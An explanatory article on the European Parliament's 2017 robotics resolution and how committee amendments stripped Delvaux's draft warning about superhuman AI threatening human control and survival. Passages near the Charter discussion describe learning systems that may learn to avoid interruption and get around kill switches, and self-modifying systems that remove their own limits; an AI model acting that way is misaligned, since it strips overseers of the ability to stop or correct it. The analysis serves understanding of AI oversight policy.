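# The European Parliament's 2017 civil law rules on robotics and its warning about superhuman AI

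## What kind of document the resolution was and who could act on it

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays when a robot causes damage. In the first draft, in May 2016, the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux warned that AI could overtake human intellect within a few decades, threatening humanity's ability to control AI and perhaps to survive. The adopted text omits this warning and includes only a clause on the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

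Three texts share this title and the file number 2015/2103(INL), so they are easy to confuse. Delvaux wrote the draft report of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), as rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and plenary. The committee report, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is the Legal Affairs Committee's version of her draft, completed by January 2017. The adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is the text the full Parliament passed and the only one of the three that states its position.

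### The right to ask for a law

Unlike members of most national parliaments, members of the European Parliament mostly cannot introduce bills. The EU treaties reserve the right to propose legislation almost entirely for the Commission, and the Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit) then amend, pass or reject its proposals. *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, a European Parliament press release from June 2022, lists the few exceptions: the Parliament's own composition, European elections and the duties of its members. Liability for robots is not among them, so the Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose legislation on it.

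Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) allows the Parliament to request a proposal from the Commission on any matter where the Parliament thinks an EU act is necessary to implement the treaties. The request needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. The Parliament had 751 seats in 2017, so a request needed 376 votes, and an absence or abstention had much the same effect as a vote against. If the Commission makes no proposal, it must tell the Parliament why.

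Rule 46 of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure sets the form of such a request. Under the version in force in January 2017 (European Parliament, 2017), the resolution had to name a legal basis for the future law and include recommendations on its content. If the law would cost money, the Parliament had to indicate where the money could come from. It could also set a deadline. Paragraph 65 of the robotics resolution meets the main requirements by requesting a directive (an EU law that fixes a result and leaves each member state to write it into national law) based on Article 114, the treaty's internal market clause. The paragraph sets no deadline. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists Rule 47 as the basis for the file because the Parliament has since renumbered its rules.

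Under the two institutions' 2016 agreement on better law-making, the Commission must answer a request from Parliament within three months, in a formal communication that states what it intends to do. A separate framework agreement sets a timetable for the law itself. The European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026) contains the latest wording, which requires the Commission to make a proposal within a year, include it in the following year's work programme, or give detailed reasons for declining. The 2010 version, which applied to the robotics request, already had the one-year term. In 2017 the Commission therefore had to meet a deadline and explain its decision, but it could refuse to propose a law.

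The Commission often used that freedom. In the 2022 resolution that the press release announced, as Parltrack summarises it, the Parliament complained that most of its requests from 2011 until 2019 had led to no appropriate proposal. The Parliament is not a neutral judge of which proposals were appropriate, but the complaint covers the period in which the robotics request arrived, so its members could not have taken a draft law for granted. The Commission seems to have become more responsive under Ursula von der Leyen, whose team took office at the end of 2019 and promised to answer every request within three months. Paulo Rangel, the Parliament's rapporteur on the subject, credited it with almost always reacting in good time, and artificial intelligence was among the areas mentioned, according to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*.

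### Recitals, operative paragraphs and the annex

No part of the resolution is binding law, but some parts carry more weight than others. Much of the confusion about the warning comes from ignoring this difference.

The adopted resolution opens with 35 recitals, lettered A to AI, each beginning with "whereas". The recitals give reasons or background and make no requests. Recital A, for example, recalls Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. The Parliament takes positions and makes requests in the 68 numbered operative paragraphs that follow, and the opening verb of each shows how far the members wanted to go. The Parliament merely "notes" what strict liability requires in paragraph 54, but it "considers it essential" in paragraph 3 that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. It "requests" a directive in paragraph 65, the only paragraph that invokes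 Article 225.

The annex holds the recommendations that Rule 46 requires, and paragraph 65 makes them part of the request. They cover the definition and registration of smart robots, liability, and access to source code after accidents. A Charter on Robotics follows, with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

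Delvaux had put her warning about human survival in a recital, so even if the Parliament had adopted every word of it, the Commission would have had nothing to act on. The idea of "electronic persons", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, had a somewhat stronger place. It is the last of six options in paragraph 59, all of which the Parliament asked the Commission to explore when it assessed the effects of a future law. The idea does not appear in the annex, where the liability recommendations concern insurance and a compensation fund.

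The recital letters are also easy to confuse. The clause on AI surpassing human intellect is recital I in the draft report, Q in the committee report and P in the adopted resolution, because members added and removed other recitals around it. Recital I of the adopted resolution is about jobs.

The explanatory statement at the end of the committee report can also mislead. Under the Rules of Procedure, it is the rapporteur's own responsibility and never goes to a vote. The rules require it to match the motion, but the match was loose at best by the time the plenary had finished. The statement still lists a demand for criteria on copyright in works that computers or robots produce, which was in Delvaux's draft but is not in the adopted resolution.

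### The path of the file, 2015 to 2017

A committee that wants to request a law first needs permission from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups. The rapporteur then writes a draft, members propose amendments, other committees send opinions, the lead committee votes, and the plenary takes the final vote. The robotics file also had a working group as an extra stage at the beginning.

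| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2015 | The Legal Affairs Committee sets up a working group on robotics and AI |
| 31 May 2016 | Delvaux's draft report |
| 12 October to 23 November 2016 | Dates of the opinions from six other committees |
| 12 January 2017 | The Legal Affairs Committee adopts the committee report, 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions |
| 27 January 2017 | The committee tables its report for the plenary as A8-0005/2017 |
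| 15 February 2017 | Plenary debate |
| 16 February 2017 | The Parliament adopts the resolution, P8_TA(2017)0051 |

The working group's main purpose was to draft civil law rules. It included members of the committees on legal affairs, industry, the internal market and employment, and it consulted outside experts. Five other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs, who follow a file for their group and negotiate its text. Parltrack lists 926 amendments across the whole dossier, apparently including those to the other committees' draft opinions.

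On a file of this sort, a committee's opinion is a set of suggestions for parts of the text. The lead committee must vote on them but can reject them, and the committee that wrote them cannot table them again in plenary. Two of the six committees, transport and civil liberties, had more power because they took part as associated committees, a status for cases where a subject falls partly within another committee's remit. If an associated committee's amendments concern matters that belong to it alone, the lead committee must accept them without a vote. On shared matters, the associated committee can take its defeated amendments to the plenary. Delvaux's draft does not include transport or civil liberties in its list of committees giving opinions, which names only employment, environment, industry and the internal market.

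Members could debate the robotics report in plenary and propose changes to its text because it was a request under Article 225. For most reports that a committee starts on its own initiative, the Parliament's rules provide only a short presentation and restrict who may table amendments.

### Two advisory bodies

Two other EU bodies published texts on AI in the thirteen months after the vote. Neither had any formal part in the Parliament's procedure.

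The 1957 Treaty of Rome created the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). Its members, 350 of them in 2017, come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups such as farmers' and consumers' associations. National governments nominate them and the Council appoints them for five years. The EESC advises the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The treaties require those institutions to consult it on some subjects, and it can also issue an opinion on its own initiative, as it did on artificial intelligence in May 2017. The institutions may ignore its opinions, but an EESC opinion is still evidence of what organised employers and workers across Europe were able to agree on.

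The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is much smaller, with at most 15 members. The President of the Commission appoints them for their expertise in ethics, law and the natural and social sciences. They do not represent anyone else, and they take no instructions from governments or the Commission. Their advice on the ethics of new technology is not binding, but it goes directly to the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws. The Parliament's civil liberties committee suggested in its November 2016 opinion, annexed to the committee report, that the EGE could eventually help define ethical guidelines for AI. The EGE published its statement on the subject in March 2018.

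### Terms

Narrow AI is built for particular tasks. An email spam filter, for example, may sort messages better than any secretary, but it cannot plan a holiday. General AI could do any intellectual task that a human can. It could move between kinds of work like a capable new colleague who does the accounts one month and learns legal work the next. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats the world champion, and a superintelligent system would have that sort of lead in medicine, engineering, negotiation and almost everything else.

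None of these three terms appears in the adopted resolution. The European Parliament wrote of AI that could surpass "human intellectual capacity", without saying whether it meant matching people in general ability or far exceeding them. It had no generally accepted definition of AI and asked for one. It defined robots more exactly. Under paragraph 1, a smart autonomous robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, is not alive in the biological sense and has "at least a minor physical support". The ability to learn is optional. A program with no body would therefore fall outside the definition, although it is as likely as any robot to be the kind of AI Delvaux warned about.

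Legal personality, which both humans and companies have, is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. A bakery that trades as a company can own a van, sign a lease and go to court, and a customer injured by its bread sues the company rather than its shareholders. The company has these rights and duties although it has no feelings or mind. In recital T of the draft report, Delvaux asked whether robots should be classed as natural persons (humans), legal persons (such as companies), animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category.

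Strict liability is liability without fault. In many European countries a dog's owner must pay if the dog bites a passer-by, however carefully the owner held the lead. The victim has to prove the injury and that the dog caused it, but not that the owner was negligent. In paragraph 54, the Parliament described strict liability for robots in the same way, as requiring only proof of the damage and of a causal link between the robot's harmful functioning and that damage. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, to which both the draft report and the adopted resolution refer, an injured person also had to prove that the product was defective. That can be hard to prove when a robot learns from experience after it leaves the factory.

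## The warning in the draft report of May 2016

Mady Delvaux came to robotics through questions of liability. She had studied Latin, Greek and French, taught until 1989 and held several ministerial posts before entering the European Parliament in 2014. That autumn she went to a workshop on RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project on how European law should treat robots. In a July 2016 interview with the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng, published as *A European perspective on robot law* (Weng, 2016), she said the project's results "laid the cornerstone" of the Parliament's work. The project's *Final Report Summary*, in the Commission's research database CORDIS, lists its concerns as the choice of legal tools, the ethics of new technology and the protection of fundamental rights.

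Delvaux then lobbied her colleagues on the Legal Affairs Committee to set up a working group, which they did in January 2015 with her as chair. EuropaWire (2015) reported that it had members from every political group and was to run for at least a year. Delvaux later recalled monthly meetings and mentioned members from the civil liberties committee, which is not among the four committees listed in the draft report. The European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page lists meetings in June and September 2016, so the group continued its work after she finished the draft.

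### The experts and the foresight study

The committee held a public hearing on 21 April 2016, forty days before the date on the draft. The Parliament's article about the hearing, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) reprinted as *Rise of the robots*, quotes four outside speakers. Two dealt with law and standards. Pawel Kwiatkowski, of a Warsaw law firm, asked whether a robot running a complex algorithm could express intention, as a party to a contract must. Andrea Bertolini, of the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, wanted a European agency to develop technical standards.

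The other two had wider worries. Niel Bowerman of Oxford University thought that some advances in AI could be destabilising and that some nations might adapt badly. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, told the committee, "These things might happen sooner than we think." The article does not make clear which things he meant.

The committee had also asked for a foresight study. Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos explain in *How will robots change our lives* (2016) that the Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, launched it to give the working group evidence. The study covered cyber-physical systems (networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world) and looked ahead to 2050. Researchers first scanned technical trends in seven areas, including farming, health care, energy and transport. Technical experts and social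 scientists then considered how these trends might affect people, and built scenarios to explore future concerns. In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the researchers worked back from these concerns to the current laws that might need changing.

According to van Woensel and colleagues' summary, the study's conclusions concern liability, data ownership, privacy and the safety of people who work near machines, but not AI that surpasses human intellect. Delvaux may still have drawn on discussions during the study, since Maastricht University's records list two workshops before her draft, on 14 January and 18 February 2016. But the Parliament's research service did not announce the finished study until 30 June, and Delvaux did not cite it in the draft. The reference to it at the head of the adopted resolution was added later.

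### Where the warning may have come from

Delvaux gave no source for recital I and did not explain its origin in either of her long interviews that year. But two people with ties to research on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) spoke to her committee shortly before she completed the text.

One was Bowerman, whose evidence to the committee was listed by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, among the work of its policy team. The other was Häggström. His new book, *Here Be Dragons*, is an introduction to existential risk that discusses artificial superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, recommended it as such in its June newsletter, carried by the Future of Life Institute (2016). Max Andersson, a member of the European Parliament,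 also hosted a talk by Häggström on 21 April. The poster for the talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was about whether AI carries risks and how to manage them. It gives no year, but the day and month match the hearing. Andersson was a shadow rapporteur on the robotics file, according to Parltrack, so he helped negotiate the text.

This documents contact but not influence. Neither man is on record as proposing the recital, and the quotations from the hearing contain nothing about human survival. By comparison, Bertolini asked the committee for a European agency and the draft includes one, which is a much closer match between an expert's request and Delvaux's text.

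Other influences are plausible because they were well known. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out that year, and the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) summed up his main fear as a runaway superintelligence that could threaten human survival. Delvaux's recital follows the same sequence, in which AI overtakes people, they struggle to control it, and their survival comes into doubt. By 2016, though, anyone who read newspapers could have learned of this sequence without reading the book.

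In January 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The committee's staff knew of the letter by the autumn of 2016, because their draft programme for a workshop on 17 October, the European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), listed two speakers, Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan, as signatories. The opening session was titled "Will artificial intelligence bring in utopia or destruction?" and included an unfilled keynote slot on AI as a threat to human development. The programme came more than four months after the draft report, so it cannot show where the recital came from.

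Later writers linked Bostrom and Hawking to the Parliament's work more firmly than the evidence allows. When the committee voted in January 2017, International Business Times suggested that European lawmakers seemed to be listening to Bostrom, but this was a journalist's guess. Verhofstadt (2017), a former Belgian prime minister then leading the Parliament's liberal group, wrote that Hawking had pointed to the legislative work under way in Europe. In that case Hawking was responding to the politicians. The April hearing seems the most likely route by which the warning reached the draft, but the evidence is circumstantial.

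### Recital I, clause by clause

The warning is one sentence of just over sixty words in Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament. It is the last in a series of recitals on risk. The earlier ones cover jobs and inequality, physical safety and hacking, personal data, and the effect on human dignity of replacing carers with robots.

The warning opens with "a possibility" that AI will overtake people "within the space of a few decades". Counted from 2016, that might mean any time up to about 2050. Delvaux offered no forecast, survey or expert opinion in support.

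She wrote that AI could "surpass human intellectual capacity" in that time. Calculators and chess programs had already surpassed people at particular tasks, so the sentence makes sense only if she meant intellect in general, or at least enough of it to affect who is in charge. She set no threshold. The claim does not depend on machines being conscious. In recital L, on Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, she treated self-awareness as a separate matter that might never arise.

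The danger arises only if AI overtakes people "in a manner which, if not prepared for," causes trouble. This wording implies that some ways of being overtaken are harmless and that people who prepare can deal with the rest. The second assumption is optimistic. A pessimist would reply that nobody can prepare for an opponent who plans better than they do, and some would add that nobody would know whether the preparations had worked until it was too late. Delvaux did not argue the point or say who should prepare and how.

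The warning centres on loss of control, and here too the wording is mild. AI could "pose a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and people may be able to meet a challenge. She also assumed, without saying so, that people control their machines largely because they are cleverer than the machines. A zookeeper is weaker than a tiger but stays safe by thinking further ahead, and would be in difficulty with a tiger that thought further ahead still. But people often manage to direct those who know more than they do. A hospital board can dismiss a brilliant surgeon because contracts, courts and colleagues support its decision. Which comparison fits better depends on whether an AI would have aims that conflict with those of its makers and whether it could act on them before anyone intervened, neither of which the recital addresses.

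The warning ends with humanity's destiny and survival, introduced by the words "consequently, perhaps also". "Consequently" makes both harms depend on the loss of control, and "perhaps" makes them uncertain even then. The two harms are very different, since humanity could stop being "in charge of its own destiny" and still live in comfort, with machines making every important decision. The final phrase concerns humanity's capacity "to ensure the survival of the species". Read strictly, it means that people might lose the power to guarantee their own survival, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that they will die out.

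Delvaux described a possible event that could, without preparation, cause a difficulty that might become fatal. She did not forecast a catastrophe. Her hedges limit what she claimed, but they do not make the risk small. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives an even chance to each of four steps: AI overtakes people within a few decades, nobody has prepared, control fails, and humanity dies out. The chance of extinction is then about 6 per cent. Most governments would act on a far smaller chance of a far smaller disaster. A reader who gave each step one chance in ten would arrive at one in ten thousand, and the draft gives no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

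### Unbounded prosperity and a law for 10 to 15 years

Five recitals earlier, Delvaux had written that in the longer term robotics and AI had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity". This claim is as sweeping as the warning and no better supported. A machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could plausibly bring either the prosperity or the danger, yet she did not connect the two or ask whether avoiding the danger would delay the prosperity.

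The law she asked for covered a much shorter period. In paragraph 25 of the draft, she requested legislation on questions "foreseeable in the next 10-15 years", or until between 2026 and 2031. For later developments, she asked the Commission to propose an update once it was possible to build robots with more autonomy than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. This is the draft's only request for legislation that could cover the AI described in recital I.

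The recital implies that people must prepare before AI overtakes them, but the update would start only once unpredictably autonomous machines had become feasible, and EU laws usually take years to pass. Delvaux could have answered that legislators cannot write useful rules for a machine nobody can describe. She did call for a gradual and cautious approach in the manner of Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, beginning with civil liability.

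The draft report came closest to preparing for superhuman AI when it proposed a European Agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. Under paragraphs 8 and 9, the agency would employ technical and ethical experts, monitor applications, recommend regulation and report to the Parliament every year. Delvaux described its work in terms of robotics applications, standards and consumer protection, and did not ask it to follow progress towards general AI, though such an agency might at least have noticed the danger coming.

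### What the Charter on Robotics could prevent

The annexed Charter contains most of the draft's practical safeguards. Its voluntary code of conduct for engineers rests on four principles familiar from medical ethics: robots should act in people's best interests, they should not harm anyone, people should be free to decide how they deal with robots, and the benefits should be shared fairly. Only humans count as responsible agents. Engineers should remain accountable for effects on "present and future generations" and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Research funders should ask for a risk assessment with every proposal. A commentary on Robohub, a robotics news site, welcomed the idea of risk assessments and noted that a British standard on the ethical risks of robots, published in April 2016, already offered guidance.

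Two further documents give responsibilities to research ethics committees and users. The code for committees calls for independent reviewers from several disciplines, who should keep monitoring a project after approving it. If they find that researchers are conducting it unethically, they should consider withdrawing approval and requiring the researchers to suspend or end the work. The licence for users mainly lists what they may and may not do. For example, they may expect a robot to do whatever its makers explicitly designed it for, but they may not turn it into a weapon.

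The licence for designers is the most technical. Designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as these fit reasonable design objectives. They should make sure that experts can reconstruct the steps behind a robot's decision, and develop tools for tracing its behaviour from the design stage on. They also need a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment.

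These rules are sensible for ordinary robots. A factory worker whose sleeve has caught in a robot arm needs a stop button, and a court deciding who pays for the injury needs a log of what the arm did. The kind of AI described in recital I is a harder case. The best principle to test on it is reversibility, which Delvaux called "a necessary condition of controllability". Under this principle, the robot has a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that users can return to an earlier, good state. A warehouse robot that stacks boxes in the wrong aisle can move them back, but a published secret or a completed payment is harder to reverse, and an injury can't be undone. The user also has to recognise the mistake, which is difficult when the machine understands the situation better than the user does. And because the model is part of the robot, the user has to trust the same system they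 are trying to check.

Kill switches have a similar weakness. A switch protects people only if they know when to press it and the machine does nothing to stop them. Researchers were still working on the second condition at the time. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong presented *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which the Future of Humanity Institute described as a method for ensuring that overseers can repeatedly interrupt certain learning systems. These systems learn by trial and error to collect rewards. If an interruption reduces a system's reward, the system may learn to avoid being interrupted, even without malice or self-awareness. A designer could therefore comply with the licence by installing a switch and still have a machine that learned to get around it.

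Traceable decisions would help more, because researchers who can follow a system's reasoning may catch a dangerous plan early. But the licence is mainly about explaining and accounting for what a robot has done, which suits courts and insurers. If people had already lost control of a very capable system, an accurate record of how it happened would be of limited use.

The other difficulty is scope. The draft's definition of a smart robot, like the adopted one, requires a body, and the licence requires ethical review before tests of a robot in a real environment or with human participants. A program running in a data centre might fall outside both. The wider duties could cover it, particularly the precautionary principle and the risk assessment for funding, because a funder could ask about loss of control as well as physical injury. But these duties are voluntary, and the code's benchmark applies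 to people who take part in research, whose risk should normally be no greater than in ordinary life.

The Charter would have dealt with some of the dangers of ordinary robots but answered recital I only in small part, and Delvaux did not claim that it did more. It was an ethical supplement to a request for civil law, and her main subject remained compensation for damage.

### Delvaux's explanations and the first press coverage

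Her public comments in 2016 dealt with more immediate concerns than the recital did. Around the time of the April hearing she spoke of "urgent questions", and her examples were drones already in use and self-driving cars about to reach the roads. When Weng asked her in July why laws on AI and robotics were necessary at all, she replied that existing law did not fit autonomous machines, that Europe might lose the economic benefits if it was slow, and that citizens needed protection for their privacy, data and security. She called a legal status for robots a possible second step, after more pressing problems such as self-driving cars.

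In October she gave another interview, Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), and said that she had known nothing about robots when she began and did not like science fiction. Working on the report had made her friendlier to the technology. She thought some liability issues were not yet urgent but might be in 10 to 15 years. She singled out the danger that people might confuse androids with humans, and she favoured keeping a human in the loop. Neither interviewer asked about recital I and she did not bring it up. She may have considered it a minor clause, or the questions may just have been about other things. TheJournal.ie reported that she used stronger language in January 2017, when she warned the news site EurActiv of an "apocalyptic scenario" in which robots turn on their masters.

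The press reported on the draft about three weeks after its date. A Reuters story of 21 June, published by Fortune as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), led with the proposed legal status and the possibility that owners would have to pay social security for their robots. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the proposals would stunt the industry. The story does not mention human survival. Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots*, a summary for people who follow internet policy, also omits the warning.

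CNNMoney quoted the warning the next day, but started after the words "there is a possibility", replaced "perhaps" with an ellipsis and cut the clause about destiny. Readers therefore saw the challenges to control and to survival side by side, without two of Delvaux's hedges. CNNMoney also reversed the draft's point about Asimov's laws, reporting that they should apply if robots became self-aware. Delvaux had written that until robots became self-aware, the laws should be treated as addressed to designers, producers and operators, since they cannot be turned into machine code.

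Gizmodo's *Robots in Europe Could Become ‘Electronic Persons’* quoted nearly the whole recital, including the word "perhaps", to make fun of it, and remarked that the motion "casually touches on the destruction of mankind". The quotation differs slightly from the draft of 31 May, with "some decades" instead of "a few decades" and "might" instead of the first "could". The writer may have had another version, but the article does not explain the difference.

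Officials were more guarded. A spokesperson for the Commission told CNNMoney that it was following the Parliament's work "very closely". Some months later, before the plenary vote, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that sources in Brussels considered the report far-fetched, and that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or draft a law on robot liability.

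## How the committee removed the warning, October 2016 to January 2017

The Legal Affairs Committee removed Delvaux's warning before sending her text to the full Parliament. The committee's report keeps only the possibility that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term, and the adopted resolution has the same sentence. The recital containing it changed from I to Q because committee members added a net eight recitals before it, and then to P because the plenary dropped a recital on job losses and a possible robot tax.

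### Five amendments to one sentence

Members tabled at least 359 amendments to the draft, in two volumes that Parltrack lists in its file on the procedure. The first volume, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), is dated 26 October and contains amendments 1 to 132. Five of them concern recital I, but none of these has a written justification, so a reader can only infer the members' reasons from the wording and from whatever else they proposed.

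Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all of the liberal group ALDE, proposed deleting the recital (amendment 60), which would have left no mention of superhuman AI in the resolution. They also proposed deleting the opening recital on Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, and replacing the next one, Delvaux's statement that humankind stood on the threshold of a new industrial revolution, with a drier sentence about falling production costs, EU values and fundamental rights. The committee adopted a separate proposal by Schaake and van Miltenburg to replace the recital on faulty code and hacking with one about developers building in security and ethics from the outset.

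Kallas went further by opposing the European agency and asking for an assurance that future initiatives would not stifle innovation, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The liberals probably found the draft too speculative and too quick to regulate. It is unclear whether they thought the danger was unreal or just out of place in a text on civil law.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the centre-right EPP group, proposed ending the recital after the claim that AI could surpass human intellect (amendment 61), which removed the references to control, destiny and survival. Oddly, he kept the timescale of a few decades, the part a sceptic could most easily attack. The English version ends with the words "in a manner", left over from the deleted clause, but Voss wrote in German, so the slip may be the translator's. He proposed a similar change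 to another recital, in which Delvaux had written that effects on human dignity might be hard to estimate when robots replace carers. Voss's version stated flatly that human dignity is inviolable in any dealings between robots and people. He seems to have preferred legal principles to speculation about harm.

Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian nationalist in the conservative ECR group, kept all the dangers but made them more remote (amendment 62). He made them depend on whether people had "closely monitored" AI, rather than whether they had prepared for it, and placed them "at some future point". Monitoring is less demanding than preparing, though an authority can start it at once. Dzhambazki was uneasy about both AI and regulation. He wanted the opening recital to add that people had feared intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them, but elsewhere he warned against over-regulation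 "at a too early stage".

Notis Marias, a Greek member of the same group, inserted "to some degree" after the words about surpassing human intellect (amendment 63). This makes the forecast easier to believe. But he left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so in his version even a partial lead over humans could endanger human control of AI and human survival. Taken literally, this is more alarming than the original, though he may not have intended that.

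Delvaux, a member of the Socialist group S&D, amended her own recital (amendment 64). She replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" but kept all the dangers in the text, including the danger to human survival. A forecast without a date is hard to disprove, but it also puts little pressure on anyone to act, because each parliament can leave the problem to the next. She may have dropped the date because she could not support it, or because she hoped to save the rest of the recital.

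### The sentence that survived

Three of the five amendments, by Dzhambazki, Marias and Delvaux, would have kept the warning of a danger to human control and survival, but the committee chose a sentence without it.

That sentence matches Voss's and Delvaux's amendments combined. Voss's removed the danger to survival but still had AI surpassing human intellect within a few decades, which Delvaux's changed to "in a long-term perspective" while keeping the danger. The adopted text says "in the long-term" instead.

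The most likely explanation is a compromise. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs usually negotiate a joint text to replace competing amendments on a contested passage. Voss and Delvaux belonged to the two largest groups in the Parliament, and the liberals wanted no recital at all, so a sentence without consequences was their next best option. But this is an inference from the wording. The amendments do not show who suggested the joint text or whether Delvaux resisted it, and someone could have written the same short sentence independently.

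The final committee vote on 12 January also gives little evidence of what members thought of individual recitals. Of the seven members who had signed the five amendments, the committee report lists only Delvaux and Dzhambazki as present. The vote covered the whole report, so the 17 members in favour did not necessarily agree with every recital.

The cut left the recital with no clear purpose. Delvaux's version had given a reason to prepare for superhuman AI, but a reader of the adopted version could as easily conclude that such AI would be welcome, or that it did not matter.

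The recital that now follows it calls for "the possibility of human control and verification" in automated decision-making. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, had proposed this recital in amendment 65, to be placed directly after Delvaux's warning, and the committee adopted it word for word. Andersson had hosted Häggström's talk on AI risk, so he probably knew the argument about superhuman AI, but his recital concerns companies, officials and courts that rely on algorithms, such as a bank that lets software decide who gets a loan. He proposed no change to the warning itself.

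### Hawking and robots that modify themselves

Marias's amendment 45 would have added a recital naming "the alienation of human nature itself" as the main concern about robotics, which he thought most of the industry was developing without conditions. It also mentioned objections from internationally acknowledged scholars such as Stephen Hawking. The English translation misspells Hawking's first name and refers to "technical intelligence", presumably meaning artificial intelligence.

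Marias did not explain what Hawking objected to. Hawking feared human extinction, while Marias worried more about what technology would do to human nature, as his other proposals in Parltrack's *Activities of Notis MARIAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* show. He wanted to prohibit any permanent enhancement of human abilities intended to create "more productive meta-humans", and to make protecting humanity from such risks a precondition for developing robotics. None of this is in the adopted resolution, which names no scientist who had warned about AI.

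The Civil Liberties Committee came closer to the problem of control. In an opinion approved on 17 November 2016 by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions, it said that robots and AI capable of self-learning "or even evolving to self-modify" should be subject to robust laws or principles. Its examples were a ban on robots killing or injuring people and a duty for robots to follow human orders and stay under human control. The draft opinion had already covered self-learning and obedience. Parltrack's *40 Amendments of Daniela AIUTO related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that members of Italy's populist Five Star Movement proposed adding self-modification.

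Self-modification matters because a system that can rewrite itself may also rewrite its rules. A program that changes its own code might remove a limit simply because the limit slows it down, whereas an ordinary thermostat cannot change the maximum temperature its maker set. The committee relied on a rule of obedience, which works only if it remains in place after the system rewrites itself. Its members did not discuss this difficulty, though they acknowledged that defining such principles and putting them into practice would take more research on the ethics of AI.

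They also addressed more immediate dangers. The same paragraph covers machines that collect and share sensitive information. Elsewhere in the opinion, they repeated a demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on human control over armed drones.

The Legal Affairs Committee did not adopt the wording on self-modification, although Civil Liberties had the stronger position of an associated committee. It did accept a related idea from amendment 74, which proposed that giving robots autonomy and self-learning should be subject to Asimov's laws. Michał Boni, the Polish rapporteur for the Civil Liberties opinion, had tabled the amendment with the Maltese member Therese Comodini Cachia. The committee included such robots in its new recital on Asimov's laws.

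### The other long-term passages

Members also rewrote or removed the draft's other statements about the distant future and added two requests or demands that could apply to that future.

| Subject | Draft report, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Recital L: until robots become self-aware, "if ever", the laws apply to designers, producers and operators | Recital T: the laws apply to the same people, including for robots with built-in autonomy and self-learning; no mention of self-awareness |
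| Prosperity | Recital D: potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term | Recital E: no such forecast |
| Updating the law | Paragraph 25: the Commission should propose an update once robots with unpredictable autonomy become possible | Paragraph 51: no such request |
| Human control | No general demand | Paragraph 3: humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times" |
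| Research on risks | Paragraph 4: research with "short-term verification", to understand real risks and opportunities | Paragraph 7: research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |

The adopted recital applies Asimov's laws to people, however much a robot learns on its own. This is less imaginative than allowing for self-aware robots, but more useful to a lawyer, because the laws always apply to a human being. The European Parliament kept the footnote that quotes the laws, including Asimov's later addition that a robot may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. This fictional law is the resolution's only reference to harm to humanity as a whole.

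The rapporteur, Delvaux, proposed deleting the forecast of unbounded prosperity, as did Marias and Dzhambazki. Another Greek member, Eleftherios Synadinos, wanted to qualify it with the words "in theory". The draft therefore lost its most hopeful long-term claim as well as its most frightening one. This suggests that many members disliked bold claims about the distant future in general, not just the warning of danger.

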